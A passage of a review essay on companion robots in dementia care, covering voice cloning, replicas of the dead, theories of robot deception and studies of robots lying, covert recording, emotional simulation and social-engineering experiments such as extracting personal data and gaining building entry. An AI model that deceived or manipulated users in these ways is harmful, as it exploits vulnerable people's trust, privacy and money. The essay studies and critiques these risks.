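A maker has to copy a person's way of talking separately from their voice and face. To do this, the maker could give the robot's language model samples of the person's messages and instruct it to reply in the same style. But the specialists whom Ashok and colleagues consulted doubted that a prompt alone could keep any robot's personality steady for months. Imitating a particular person is harder still, because the user knows the original.

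Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) report in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* that a voice carries little personality by itself. Participants first rated someone they knew, from memory, on traits such as extraversion and likability. They then rated an on-screen character twice, once with a clone of that person's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. The character's face and words stayed the same. If the familiar voice had carried over that person's personality, the character's ratings should have moved closer to the real person's.

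The ratings mostly did not move significantly closer. Among 17 students who heard their lecturer's voice, they did so on likability and agreeableness, but not on the other five measures. Among 65 followers of two social media creators, neither effect reappeared, and the only significant change was in extraversion, where the average gap shrank from 1.19 points to 1.02 (p = 0.041). That is weak evidence, because Kuch and colleagues tested eight measures without correcting for the number of tests. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one significant result by luck is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three.

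Participants often recognised the familiar voice but pointed out where it differed from the original, and their most common complaint was the character's stiff face. These results suggest that a familiar voice is not enough to make a machine seem like the person it imitates. But the character recited test sentences and trivia, which neither the lecturer nor the creators would have said in conversation. A robot with a body, or with the person's expressions and anecdotes, might well seem more like them.

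The anecdotes could come from a memory store like the ones that hold facts about the user. Engineers would fill it with the copied person's diaries and messages, or with stories from relatives. The store would contain only what somebody recorded, and most of a married couple's shared memories are never written down. If the widow asks about a holiday that no diary mentions, the robot can say it has no record of it, which weakens the resemblance, or its language model may make up a plausible account. She would notice the error if her memory were good, but if she has dementia, she might come to remember the made-up events as real.

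### What dementia caregivers asked for

People other than manufacturers also want robots to resemble someone. For *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, Moharana, Panduro and colleagues spent six months working with families affected by dementia. They got to know three day-care centres, sat in on weekly support groups and interviewed five social workers. They then held one-hour workshops with 13 family caregivers aged 62 to 85, most of them women looking after a spouse, and three nursing students. The participants built models from foam shapes, added cards to show what each robot could do, and produced ten designs.

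All of the caregivers chose speech as the most natural way to interact with a robot. More than half wanted it to use their own voice, because they thought the person they cared for would pay more attention to it. Diane's design, the Amigo Robot, was a cylinder like a smart speaker. It had her voice, followed her speech patterns and showed a picture of her face, so that her husband would feel safe when he was alone at home. Sandra had trouble getting the man she looked after to take his pills, and often told him that the doctor said they were important. She wanted a robot with the doctor's voice.

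Many of the designs were a response to exhaustion, and five of the ten robots were mainly for coping with repeated questions. Linda's mother could ask where they were going more than twenty times in a ten-minute drive. A robot with Linda's voice would be more patient than Linda in this respect, because it could answer the twentieth time as kindly as the first.

Moharana and colleagues write that people with dementia trust robots that resemble people they already know. Kubota and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, repeat this as a finding, but the original study did not test trust. Its robots were foam models, and the people with dementia who would have lived with them did not design or try them. The workshops established what caregivers want and what they expect to work.

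### Turing deception

Kubota and colleagues use the term "Turing deception" for a person's belief that she is dealing with a human when she is dealing with a robot. The name refers to Alan Turing, who proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Moharana and colleagues also apply the term to someone who does not know whether she is dealing with a human or a robot. If a robot imitates a particular person, such as the user's daughter, the user may make the more specific mistake of thinking that the robot is her daughter, or that her daughter is speaking through it.

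The second of these mistakes does not require a lifelike body. A familiar voice coming from a plastic object usually means that a real person is speaking at the other end, as with a telephone. Diane's husband would correctly recognise his wife's voice and have good reason to think she had rung him, even though she was not speaking.

Anyone might briefly mistake a robot for the person it resembles. Someone without dementia can correct the mistake by remembering who bought the robot and what they said about it, or by asking it a question that only the real person could answer. Dementia weakens these checks. A woman with dementia may forget an explanation within minutes, and because her lucidity varies, she may treat the robot as a machine in the morning and believe it is her daughter by the evening. Kubota and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues that people could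 get used to robots earlier in life, but note that this may be impossible for someone whose memory is already failing.

A notice in the box or an explanation on the first day is therefore not enough. Periodic reminders would help users who forget what they were told, and Eastern Eye reports that a Chinese draft standard includes them. But a woman who believes her daughter is keeping her company would learn from each reminder that she is alone.

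### Robots modelled on the dead

A copy of a dead person has to rely on surviving material, and the person cannot correct it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes up Morris and Brubaker's idea of a "generative ghost", using the example of an AI system trained on a late matriarch's diaries, messages and videos. Her family talks to it for decades, and it retells her stories and helps settle disputes by her principles. Leibo and colleagues ask whether her great-grandchildren might come to see it as an ancestor to whom they owe care.

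The example is a thought experiment about software. UBTech's donated robots could give such a ghost a body if any of them depict people who have died, but this is still only a plan. A body would change the relationship because a companion robot stays in the living room and, like ElliQ, may start a conversation itself, whereas a ghost on a phone is silent until someone opens the app.

A widow who remembers that her husband is dead can decide to talk to a robot copy of him. But if dementia has made her forget his death, the robot will seem to confirm that he is alive, and reminding her that it is only a robot may lead her to ask where he is. Her family would have to decide in advance how the robot should answer.

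### The case for and against imitation

A woman who can no longer learn to use new devices already knows her daughter's voice. If a robot's copy of that voice calms her when she is alone, her comfort is real even though her daughter is absent. But a poor copy could unsettle her. Lavan and colleagues note, citing related work, that how favourably people judge a clone of a familiar voice depends on how closely it resembles the original.

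Families can also provide much of the comfort without pretence. Diane could record messages for her husband, and the robot could say they are recordings before playing them. However, much of what the caregivers wanted was help with new questions, and a recording cannot deal with all of them. A voice clone that is recognisable but plainly synthetic might be a reasonable compromise. In *It's not a representation of me*, 52% of responses favoured a robotic-sounding clone because listeners could tell that it was not human.

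Kubota and colleagues suggest that giving a robot a caregiver's face or voice could encourage people with dementia to eat, take their medicine or go back to bed. They propose these as possible uses but do not report testing them. Such a robot could do a lot of good for a woman who refuses food from everyone but her daughter. But she would also be more willing to do other things it asked. Kubota and colleagues point out that she might give it personal information she would otherwise keep to herself, and a criminal or a salesman could take advantage of that.

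Giving the robot a doctor's voice raises the problem of borrowed authority. Sandra could argue that she already invokes the doctor, who really did prescribe the pills, but she is passing on advice that the doctor gave. A robot with the doctor's voice appears to be giving the advice itself, and it would sound just as authoritative if the prescription had changed the week before. The family could restrict the robot to sentences the doctor has approved, which would keep most of the benefit for Sandra's purpose while ruling out open conversation in the doctor's voice.

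The main worry about robots that resemble someone who has died is their effect on grief. A widow who can talk to a robot version of her husband every evening may find it harder to accept his death. People keep photographs and voicemail messages for decades, and few would call that harmful, but the comparison is only partly convincing because a robot can also say new things. Whether a robot prolongs or eases grief probably varies from person to person, and researchers would have to follow bereaved users for months or years to find out.

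The person being copied may not have agreed to it. A few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, so a relative can do it from an old voice message without asking. Researchers handle consent differently. Kuch and colleagues used voices with their owners' permission or from material authorised for the study, while Tang and Groh cloned public figures' voices from YouTube recordings with an ethics board's approval. A customer who orders a robot with a celebrity's face cannot give permission on the celebrity's behalf.

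It is also unclear how much of a person's voice a maker can use without consent. Tang and Groh used commercial software to blend two speakers' voices in varying proportions, and listeners took the blend for the original speaker in 38% of answers. A maker could sell such a blend as a new voice, even though the original speaker's relatives might still recognise her.

Consent is easier to obtain for many of the uses that caregivers proposed, because the caregiver would be offering their own voice, as Diane was. But if Diane agrees to let a robot tell her husband in her voice that lunch is ready, she has not agreed to everything a language model might say to him. She would need to know who will hear the voice, what it may talk about and how she can withdraw her permission, including after a divorce or a change of supplier. A dead person has consented only if they gave permission while they were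 alive. A daughter who hands over her late father's voicemails shows that she wants the robot, but not that he would have agreed to it.

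## When a robot's behaviour counts as deception

Healthy adults who stroke a robot seal usually know it is a machine, though they may half believe it enjoys the attention. Some people with dementia mistake it for a live animal. Whether the robot's maker has deceived either group depends on whether deception requires an intention to mislead, and on how wrong a person's belief has to be.

### Whether deception requires an intention

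*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes the main positions. Sharkey and Sharkey focus on the person who holds the false belief, and in their view a robot can deceive someone even if nobody intended it to. Sorell and Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its design misleads people into taking it for a real human or animal and someone intended this. By their standard, robot deception is rare because few people are fooled for long.

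The use of dolls in dementia care supports the Sharkeys' view that deception doesn't require intent. Staff sometimes give toy dolls to people with dementia, some of whom believe they are holding a real baby. The toymaker only meant to amuse children, but the belief is just as false, and affects the person in the same way, as if he had meant to mislead. Anyone who wants to protect users should therefore look first at what those users believe, though intention matters more in deciding whom to blame.

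Such a wide definition could count a vacuum cleaner as deceptive because its owner decides that it is shy, although that mistake is mostly his own. A reasonable test for blaming the maker is whether the maker could have foreseen the false belief. Matthias makes a similar point about machines that say "I love you", whose makers may not intend anyone to believe it but can foresee that some people will. Kim Ji-hee may have meant the Hyodol doll's line about waiting all day for its owner only as a warm greeting, but given how old most owners are, it is easy to foresee that some will think the doll was lonely without them.

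Sorell and Draper's other requirement, that people must take the robot for a real human or animal, is also too strict. A woman can know that her robot is not alive and still believe that it understands her symptoms or would notice if she fell. If she is wrong, that belief could do her more harm than mistaking a toy seal for a real one.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception by what the false impression is about. *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes his definitions.

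In external state deception, the robot gives a false signal about something in the world outside it. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) includes an example written for an experiment. A woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease asks her robot assistant at home when her husband will be back. He died about three years ago, but she cannot remember this. The robot tells her that he will be home soon.

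A robot commits superficial state deception when it suggests that it has an ability or inner state it lacks. The Hyodol doll does this when it says it loves its owner.

In hidden state deception, by contrast, the robot conceals an ability or inner state that it does have. For example, a companion robot might close its eyes at night while its camera keeps recording, and its owner might undress in front of it, thinking it is switched off. Rosero and colleagues note that users who discover a concealed ability may feel betrayed, and writers on the subject worry that their relationship with the robot would not recover.

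One robot can deceive its owner in all three ways within a minute. It might say that it has missed her, promise a visit from her daughter that nobody has arranged, and then turn off its light while its microphone stays on. Copying a relative's voice can also make her believe that the relative is present. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, older people and carers objected to a robot that would speak like a family member.

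False signs of feeling are the most disputed of the three. According to Rosero and colleagues, critics fear that these signs make people easier to manipulate, or gradually make them worse at reading other people. Defenders reply that a robot's display of emotion is not deceptive if it appears consistently in suitable situations and the design gives people an accurate idea of what the robot can do. Danaher approaches the question through "ethical behaviourism", which holds, roughly, that a robot's behaviour should settle how we treat it, whatever is happening inside it. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* objects that he offers this as an ethical theory but never considers whether false signs of feeling are right or wrong.

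People who defend simulated emotion in robots have a point when a robot looks sad because its owner mentions a death, since most people would read this as good manners. A companion doll's claim to have waited all day for its owner is harder to defend, because it gives the owner a reason to feel guilty about going out.

### Levels of anthropomorphic deception

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) divides this disputed area into levels, based on what a robot's looks, words and behaviour suggest about it. They can suggest that the robot is humanlike, that it has agency (goals it pursues independently), or that it has selfhood (feelings, beliefs and a lasting identity). Each level builds on the one before.

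| Level | What the robot claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't speak | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1 | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2 | Human likeness and agency, without correction | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Only for a strong reason, such as learning or exercise |
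| 3 | Selfhood as well | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare life-or-death cases |

They say that at every level the user or a guardian should consent beforehand, and that a clause buried in a user agreement is not enough. They suggest a conversation that covers example situations, the methods the robot may use and the risks.

A robot's level depends on its claims, whatever the user reads into it. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner stays at level 0 even if its owner gives it a name. If it says "I love to vacuum!", it rises to level 3, but if it adds that it is joking and cannot really love anything, it drops to level 1. The scheme is practical because a maker can check a script for such claims without finding out what thousands of owners believe. It would also be demanding for companion robots. The Hyodol doll's declarations of love would put it at level 3, where it would need a life-or-death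 justification.

The same feature is a weakness in dementia care, where a user may remember the affection but forget the correction. Babel and colleagues admit that level 1 may not work for companions, because research suggests that a robot that keeps denying its own agency may not be effective company. They also define deception as a deliberate act but apply the term to humanlike design that nobody meant to be misleading, so their framework does not resolve the dispute over intention.

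The levels cover only what a robot claims to be, so a level 1 robot could still tell Maria, "I am just a robot, but your husband will be home soon," or secretly record her. Babel and colleagues call the framework a preliminary draft. They have applied it to three earlier experiments but have not tested it with users.

### Should the robot lie to Maria?

Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that someone who finds companionship in a robot is deceiving herself. He thinks this is wrong even if it is pleasant, because we have a duty to see the world as it is. He also thinks it is unethical to design robots that encourage the illusion.

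This duty is difficult to apply to Maria. She has forgotten that Steven is dead because of her illness, not because she is avoiding the truth. If the robot tells her, she may grieve as though hearing it for the first time, then forget and ask again that afternoon. She would be hurt by the truth without gaining the accurate view of her life that is supposed to make the pain worthwhile.

But the lie could harm her even if it comforts her at first. If she expects Steven, she may refuse to eat until he arrives, or go out to look for him. *Transitions to Long-Term Care for People Living with Dementia* argues that well-meant lies can also contribute to "social death", in which others stop treating a living person as part of society. Anyone who tells her such a lie assumes that she cannot handle the truth or take part in a meaningful conversation. If the robot answers "soon" every time, it ends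 a conversation that Maria may have started because she wanted to talk about her husband.

Matthias argues that some robot lies in health care are permissible, and he judges them by their effects on the patient's trust and autonomy. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* similarly accepts harmless deception if it breaches no trust and leaves the patient better off. The robot's lie might leave Maria better off if it calms her and she doesn't wait at the door. It probably takes few choices away from her, since she cannot remember the truth for long enough to act on it. Trust is a bigger problem. If Maria remembers the funeral in one of her clearer hours, she will know that the robot lied, and she might then stop believing what it says about her tablets.

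Wang and colleagues describe Dresser's ranking of the ways human carers depart from the truth. Distraction, redirection and going along with small errors are the mildest. Outright lies are a last resort, to protect someone from physical or psychological harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye. He told her that he was going shopping, and she was less anxious because she expected him back soon. He lied only about where he was going, since he did come back. Steven will not come back, so it will be false each time to say that he will be back soon.

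By Dresser's ranking, the robot lied too early. It could have said that Maria must be missing Steven and asked how they met. Both responses are honest and address what probably prompted her question. If she was still frightened after that, a lie might be the kindest option left.

A human carer can make that judgement afresh each time, whereas a robot gives an answer that follows a rule written in advance or that a language model generates on the spot. The robot would need to assess how lucid Maria is at that moment, which robots are not good at. A maker's standard reply would also reach many people in different conditions, including some who are only forgetful and would be insulted by it. The safer default is for a robot to acknowledge the feeling and change the subject, and to lie only if people who know the user have decided that it should.

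### Playing along

A more cheerful view is that people know what robot companions are and enjoy pretending. An adult who talks to a robot cat may be doing much the same as a child who talks to a stuffed bear.

The editorial *Sociology of emotion and affect* reports that Persson and colleagues found some support for this in five Swedish dementia care homes. Ethical guidelines required staff to introduce pet robots as robots, but staff instead watched residents' emotional reactions and let them decide for themselves what the animal was. Some residents thought it was real, some thought it was fake, and several kept the question open so that they could cuddle it as if it were real. But a few, who evidently had not agreed to pretend, became angry because they felt that staff had manipulated them into playing with a fake animal.

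*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* objects that people do not always choose to play along. Someone may know that a machine is not alive and still hesitate to hurt it or begin to care for it, without noticing the effect. The paper calls this partial deception. The observation is sound, but it uses the word "deception" too broadly. People cry at films without believing anything false about the actors, and a reluctance to hit a robot seal may be no different. The feeling becomes a problem when it changes a decision, for example if a lonely man stays at home because he thinks the robot will be sad.

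Playing along cannot excuse the lie to Maria, because she wants to know when to expect her husband and doesn't know the answer is a pretence.

### How people judge the three kinds

Rosero and colleagues recruited 498 people online, aged 18 to 84 with an average age of 37, and gave each person one of three stories to read. About a third read about Maria, and others read about Alex, who stays in a holiday rental where a housekeeping robot secretly records video. The rest read about Anita, who is carrying a couch with a robot colleague in a shop. The robot cannot feel anything but says it will be really sore tomorrow, so Anita tells it to stop and asks someone else to help.

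| Story | What the robot does | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Readers who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Makes a false statement about the world | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 (55%) |
| Alex | Conceals that it is recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 (73%) |
| Anita | Shows false signs of feeling | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 (55%) |

Readers found the robots in Maria's and Anita's stories about equally deceptive, but they approved of the robot in Maria's story and disapproved of the one in Anita's, a gap of 62 points. Like the Sharkeys, they evidently treated whether a robot deceives as a separate question from whether it does wrong.

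Only 55% of readers called the robot's answer to Maria deceptive, although it was plainly untrue. Some people may therefore think that deception requires a bad motive or a mind. In their written answers, 46 people who read about Anita mentioned the robot's programming or its inability to deceive, as did 25 who read about Alex and 14 who read about Maria.

When asked to justify the robot's behaviour, 98 of the participants who read about Maria said that it prevented harm or spared her feelings, and ten said that nothing could justify it. For the secret recording, 38 participants gave a common justification, such as security or checking the quality of the cleaning, and 58 said that there was none. Those 58 were only 36% of the 161 participants, although Brewer Gillham (2024) writes in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* that most thought the recording unjustifiable. Participants were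 also much more inclined to blame a human for the recording. Of those who read about Alex, 111 said that the owner or manager of the house was deceptive too, whereas more than three-quarters of those who read about Maria thought that only the robot had deceived her.

The stories differ in much more than the kind of deception, so these results do not show that people object to concealment as such. The lie to Maria is kind, while the recording works against the guest's interests. Readers might have been more forgiving of a robot that hid a fall detector from a frail owner who would otherwise have thrown the detector out. The story about Maria also says that ignoring her would not work and that the robot cannot call her doctor every time, but it does not mention that the robot could change the subject. Readers who approved of the lie may therefore only have preferred it to a cruel truth.

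Readers disagreed about Maria's robot. Their average approval was almost certainly above zero, but the standard deviation was 59.4 points, so many of them disapproved.

Readers of these written stories, known as vignettes, also know things that the deceived person doesn't. Every reader knew that Steven was dead and that the camera was on. A vignette can therefore measure how an informed outsider judges a deception, but not whether Maria would believe the robot, how she would feel an hour later, or whether Alex would find out. Rosero told Brewer Gillham that experiments with real or simulated encounters would probably reveal more about how people perceive such behaviour.

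### What people say they would want for themselves

*Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a June 2020 survey of 825 American adults aged 25 to 88, 60% of whom were over 64. The researchers showed them pictures of two talking robots, including ElliQ, then asked them to imagine that they had dementia and that their main carer let them believe an artificial companion was a real human.

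Of those who answered, 69.3% would be uncomfortable with this (43.6% very and 25.7% somewhat). The figure was 73% among people aged 65 and over and 64% among younger people. Women were less comfortable than men, and people who were confident with computers were more comfortable than others. The 201 people who reported memory problems did not differ significantly from the rest.

This seems to conflict with the approval of the lie to Maria, but the two studies asked different questions. Rosero and colleagues asked about one sentence said to a stranger about her husband, while Berridge and colleagues asked people about being lastingly mistaken themselves about who was keeping them company. Berridge and colleagues' respondents were also much older on average (64 against 37). People may accept a kind lie to somebody else but not want to live with one themselves. This is only a guess, because neither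 study asked the same people both questions.

The sample was also about 95% white, better educated than average and used to online surveys. A more basic difficulty is that the participants, none of whom had dementia, had to predict what they would want if they did. Some wrote that their wishes would depend on how advanced the illness was. Sixteen thought that by then they would have no opinion or would not care.

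If a healthy woman says she never wants a robot to fool her, and ten years later she is calm only when she thinks someone is with her, it is not obvious which preference her family should follow. A survey can record her earlier preference, which is better than having no record, but her family would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

### What happens with real robots

Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023), in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, analysed interviews with 22 professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Those with experience of pet robots were mostly untroubled when residents mistook the robots for real animals, and some thought the mistake was good for residents. One described asking residents whether the "little kitten" was all right in its basket. But an interviewee without that experience thought a resident might become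 distressed if they noticed that the animal never ate or drank, and that staff should introduce it as a robot as far as possible.

That worry was realistic. Another interviewee described a resident who kept getting up to fetch milk from the kitchen for her robot cat. She could not walk there safely alone and grew irritated when staff stopped her. Her false belief that the cat was real looked harmless, but it led her to risk a fall.

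The interviews are better evidence about staff attitudes than about residents. Only seven of the 22 staff had used a pet robot with residents, while the others had at most seen one and watched a five-minute video. Koh and colleagues were also reanalysing interviews about how to introduce the robots, which were not designed to ask about deception. Staff also have their own reasons to like a device that keeps residents calm.

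van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, came closer to testing emotional deception directly. They analysed data from 14 people aged 61 to 90 in two retirement villages. Each had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, talked about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. For ten of them, Pepper showed emotion in half of the sessions, speaking higher and faster with larger gestures for happiness, and lower and slower for sadness. It behaved neutrally in the other half. Four people met only the neutral version.

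The ten people accepted the robot and perceived it in much the same way whether or not it showed emotion. They saw it as more of a social being than the four others did (p = 0.046), but van Maris and colleagues compared the groups on 13 scales. If the scales are independent, at least one would reach significance by chance about half the time. These ratings are also an indirect measure, because someone can find a robot more sociable without believing that it feels anything.

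After the sessions, the researchers defined emotional deception for the participants and asked whether Pepper had done it. Three said yes, and all three found it acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Two of these three were highly attached to Pepper. The other participants said no, mainly because they regarded the robot as a machine or a tool.

This is mildly reassuring about short, factual conversations with healthy older people. The researchers deliberately kept the emotions mild and excluded two volunteers who scored low on a cognitive test. Pepper's speech recognition was not good enough, so an experimenter out of the participants' sight triggered its lines. Anyone who thought Pepper was following the conversation by itself was mistaken about its abilities, but the study was about emotions and did not measure this belief.

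The largest collection of evidence on people with dementia is Wang and colleagues' review of 26 studies with 558 participants. Only seven studies described how the robot was introduced. In four, participants were clearly told it was a robot. In two, staff or researchers left it unclear what the robot was, and in one a carer presented it much like a human baby.

Thirteen studies reported how the people running the sessions talked about the robot during them. In eight, they explained at some point that it was a machine. In five, they kept up the illusion, for instance by saying that the robot loved the participant or was coming to live with her. Some studies reported both. In another example, a person with dementia got up in the morning after hearing that a robot cat was waiting. Here a human made the false statement, so a robot that makes no claims of its own can still be part of a deception.

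None of the 26 studies reported that researchers told participants afterwards what had been artificial. The researchers may have done so without mentioning it, but if they did not, some participants may never have learned that the animal was a machine.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to say which design features cause deception. Deception is also hard to identify by observation, because a resident who talks to a robot cat may be mistaken, playing or just being polite. Wang and colleagues propose using dual-process theory, which separates quick, automatic reactions from slower, considered judgement, to distinguish a false belief from an emotional response. Researchers could then gently ask residents at different times of day what they think the robot is, instead of inferring it from a smile. They would also need to include more people in the later stages of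 dementia. Only 14 of the studies reported how severe participants' dementia was, and of the 164 people they classified, 22 had severe dementia.

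## How a companion robot could be used for fraud

Fraud is deceiving someone to get money, property or information from them. A companion robot could help a fraudster because its user may trust it, its record contains private details that would make a lie more convincing, and it may speak in a voice the user already knows.

Four kinds of wrongdoer could exploit a companion robot for fraud. A dishonest maker or seller controls the robot from the start. An outsider might take over a robot that an honest maker sold. Another might steal the robot's record of its user and use it in a phone call or message, without touching the robot. A relative or carer may already control the robot with everyone's agreement.

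Some of these dangers are documented, meaning that they happened outside research. Others are demonstrated, meaning that researchers produced them in an experiment, and the rest are conjecture. Most of the evidence about robots comes from experiments in which people told robots private facts and opened locked doors for them. No criminal was involved, so the experiments show what people will do for a robot, but not how often anyone exploits that willingness.

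### Scambots, spybots and nudgebots

*Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog, 2015) names several kinds of robot that could harm consumers. A scambot deceives people, typically to get their money. A spybot collects information about them, often without their noticing. A nudgebot steers their choices, for instance by exploiting their affection for it.

One robot can be all three. A robot is a spybot if it learns how much a widow misses her husband and reports this to someone she doesn't know about. It is also a scambot if it then tells her that a payment will bring back his lost photographs. Kubota and colleagues worry about this combination in dementia care, because the information a spybot gathers can make deception and manipulation more effective.

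Hartzog's documented examples of automated scams are software. On the dating app Tinder, bots posed as real people and tricked users into giving their credit card numbers, supposedly to verify themselves for a webcam service. The bots did this without a physical body or a long relationship with their victims. Hartzog discusses them under "nudgebots", but "scambot" would fit at least as well because they lied for money.

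In his best-known robot example, he imagines a future version of Rocco, his family's robot vacuum cleaner, with a cute face, a voice and a personality. After years of service, it coughs, looks up at him and says that it will die unless he buys it a software upgrade. Whether this is fraud depends on facts he leaves open. If Rocco would have kept working without the upgrade, its maker is lying to get money. If the maker is about to end support, the warning is true, and the objection is to the emotional pressure.

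### What people will tell a robot

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot could con people. They left 61 Italian adults, one at a time, in a room with iCub, a childlike humanoid. The participants expected to play a treasure hunt. Before it began, the robot chatted with them for three to five minutes and asked about their work, family and other personal matters. Most of its questions resembled those that banks and websites use to check someone's identity.

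Ninety-two percent of participants answered every question, and three declined only a few. Participants rated the questions' intrusiveness at 2.4 on average, on a scale where 7 meant very intrusive. Five said they felt more open with the robot because a machine cannot have ulterior motives. But an experimenter was deciding when the robot spoke, and a hidden camera and microphone were recording the room. Participants had signed a form allowing recording but did not know where the equipment was.

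This shows that a robot can collect such information, but not that it collects more than a person would, because every participant met the same robot and no comparison group answered a human interviewer or a paper form. Participants thought they would have told a person much the same. They were also in a research institute, where they had good reason to think their answers were safe. Aroyo and colleagues reply that real victims usually feel safe too, at home or in the office. That is true, but the participants' confidence was largely justified, since an ethics committee had approved the study.

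In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) tried something similar with Pepper, the humanoid that talked about ancient wonders in the retirement villages. Five people believed they were evaluating its conversation in Dutch, while a hidden operator spoke through it. The robot obtained about one item of personal information a minute. Five people are too few to give a reliable rate, and the operator supplied the conversational skill.

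A robot's manner affects how much people tell it. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), people disclosed facts and feelings in more depth to a robot that gave short responses that matched the sentiment of what they said than to one that showed no sign of listening. They disclosed most to a robot that also practised active listening. Yet they rated their closeness to the robots at about 2 out of 7. A family watching for signs of attachment could therefore miss how much the user is telling the robot.

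*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) cites an experiment in which a robot persuaded people to share intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets". In another, a robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that drew on their cultural background. That script needed information about the people, so the experiment is a small demonstration of how a profile could help a robot persuade someone.

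The paper also says that Boxie, a small robot built at MIT, got seemingly unlimited access to people's personal information because it was adorable and unthreatening. This makes Boxie sound more sinister than it was. People may have said more than they should have, but according to Hartzog, Boxie told them that it was making a film about MIT for a website, and they could press a button to send it away.

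Young children may be the least guarded. Wolfert and colleagues cite an experiment in which children aged four to six readily shared a secret with a robot, although adults had told them not to. A child's companion robot could learn about the whole household this way.

### What people will do for a robot

The treasure hunt in Aroyo and colleagues' experiment was meant to build trust in the robot. Participants had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50, and the robot gave accurate hints whenever they asked. Thirty-seven of the 61 succeeded. The robot then told them about a sixth egg, which would double their money if they found it but lose them all of it if they failed. The robot said it thought they should try.

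All 37 participants took the gamble, including 16 from the most cautious group on an earlier test of attitudes to risk. Some accepted before the robot had finished speaking. Only 16 of the 37 found the sixth egg, so the gamble was worth an average of about €6.50 (16/37 × €15). The robot's advice was bad, though participants had no way of knowing this. Afterwards, 62% said the robot had influenced their decision, and another 8% said it had in some way.

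Again, nobody received the same offer from a person or a printed card. Many people might gamble €7.50 that they had just won in a game, and some participants said they were simply pleased to keep playing. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a woman would move her savings because a robot advised it.

The people who gambled and lost liked the robot more afterwards and rated its ability higher. The winners showed neither change. Aroyo and colleagues suggest that losers felt sympathy for a childlike robot that seemed to have lost with them. The researchers compared many ratings across small groups, so the result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, losing money on a robot's advice would not necessarily make someone more careful next time.

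A newer experiment, *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), also examined trust in a robot's advice. People first took turns with a robot in a search task, then heard its recommended answer to each puzzle in a set before giving their own. The researchers warned them that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes. The paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", implies that attentiveness, which companion robots are designed to show, can make up for errors. But participants received no feedback on the robot's performance, so they had little chance to learn that its advice was poor.

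Researchers have also tested whether people will let a robot into a building. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a small wheeled robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard, where it asked passers-by to let it in. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery for a fictional food company. Wolfert and colleagues ran a similar test with a Pepper robot at a building in Ghent whose staff had strict instructions not to let anyone into the secured area. They later disguised it as a pizza delivery robot.

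| Robot asking to enter | Harvard, people alone | Harvard, groups | Ghent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 40% of 20 encounters |
| Posing as a food delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | All of about a dozen encounters |

In both places, giving the robot an apparent job greatly increased its success. A companion robot in someone's home already has a job. If that job is to remind a woman to take her tablets, she has no obvious reason to question a request that sounds like part of her care.

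Warnings did not stop people from helping the robot. Every dormitory entrance had signs telling residents not to let strangers in, and the students had received an email about thieves less than a week before. Only one of the 108 participants asked the robot whether it had card access, according to Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust*. Eight individuals and seven groups mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and 13 of these 15 helped it anyway. Some may have thought of this only when the researchers asked about their concerns afterwards.

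Booth and colleagues call this overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. But someone can open a door out of curiosity or politeness without believing this, and those who suspected a bomb were evidently not sure the robot was safe. The experiment also did not compare the robot with a human stranger. Human intruders can also get in easily. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 American report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

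In Wolfert and colleagues' remaining trial, Pepper gave four people a list of office chores, two of which carried a security risk. All four put an unknown USB stick into a laptop, and three opened a sealed envelope and showed the robot what was inside. Even if only half of all people would use the USB stick, everyone in a group of four would do so one time in 16. Wolfert and colleagues also warn that participants may have been obeying the experimenter who set up the session rather than Pepper.

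An experiment in Japan is more relevant to robots that resemble someone. It used a robot double of Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known professor who builds lifelike robots. Participants had already seen articles and videos about his achievements, and they thought their task was to judge the robot's teaching. The robot made 14 increasingly improper requests, such as deleting recordings from a computer, shredding confidential papers and hiding all this from the experimenter.

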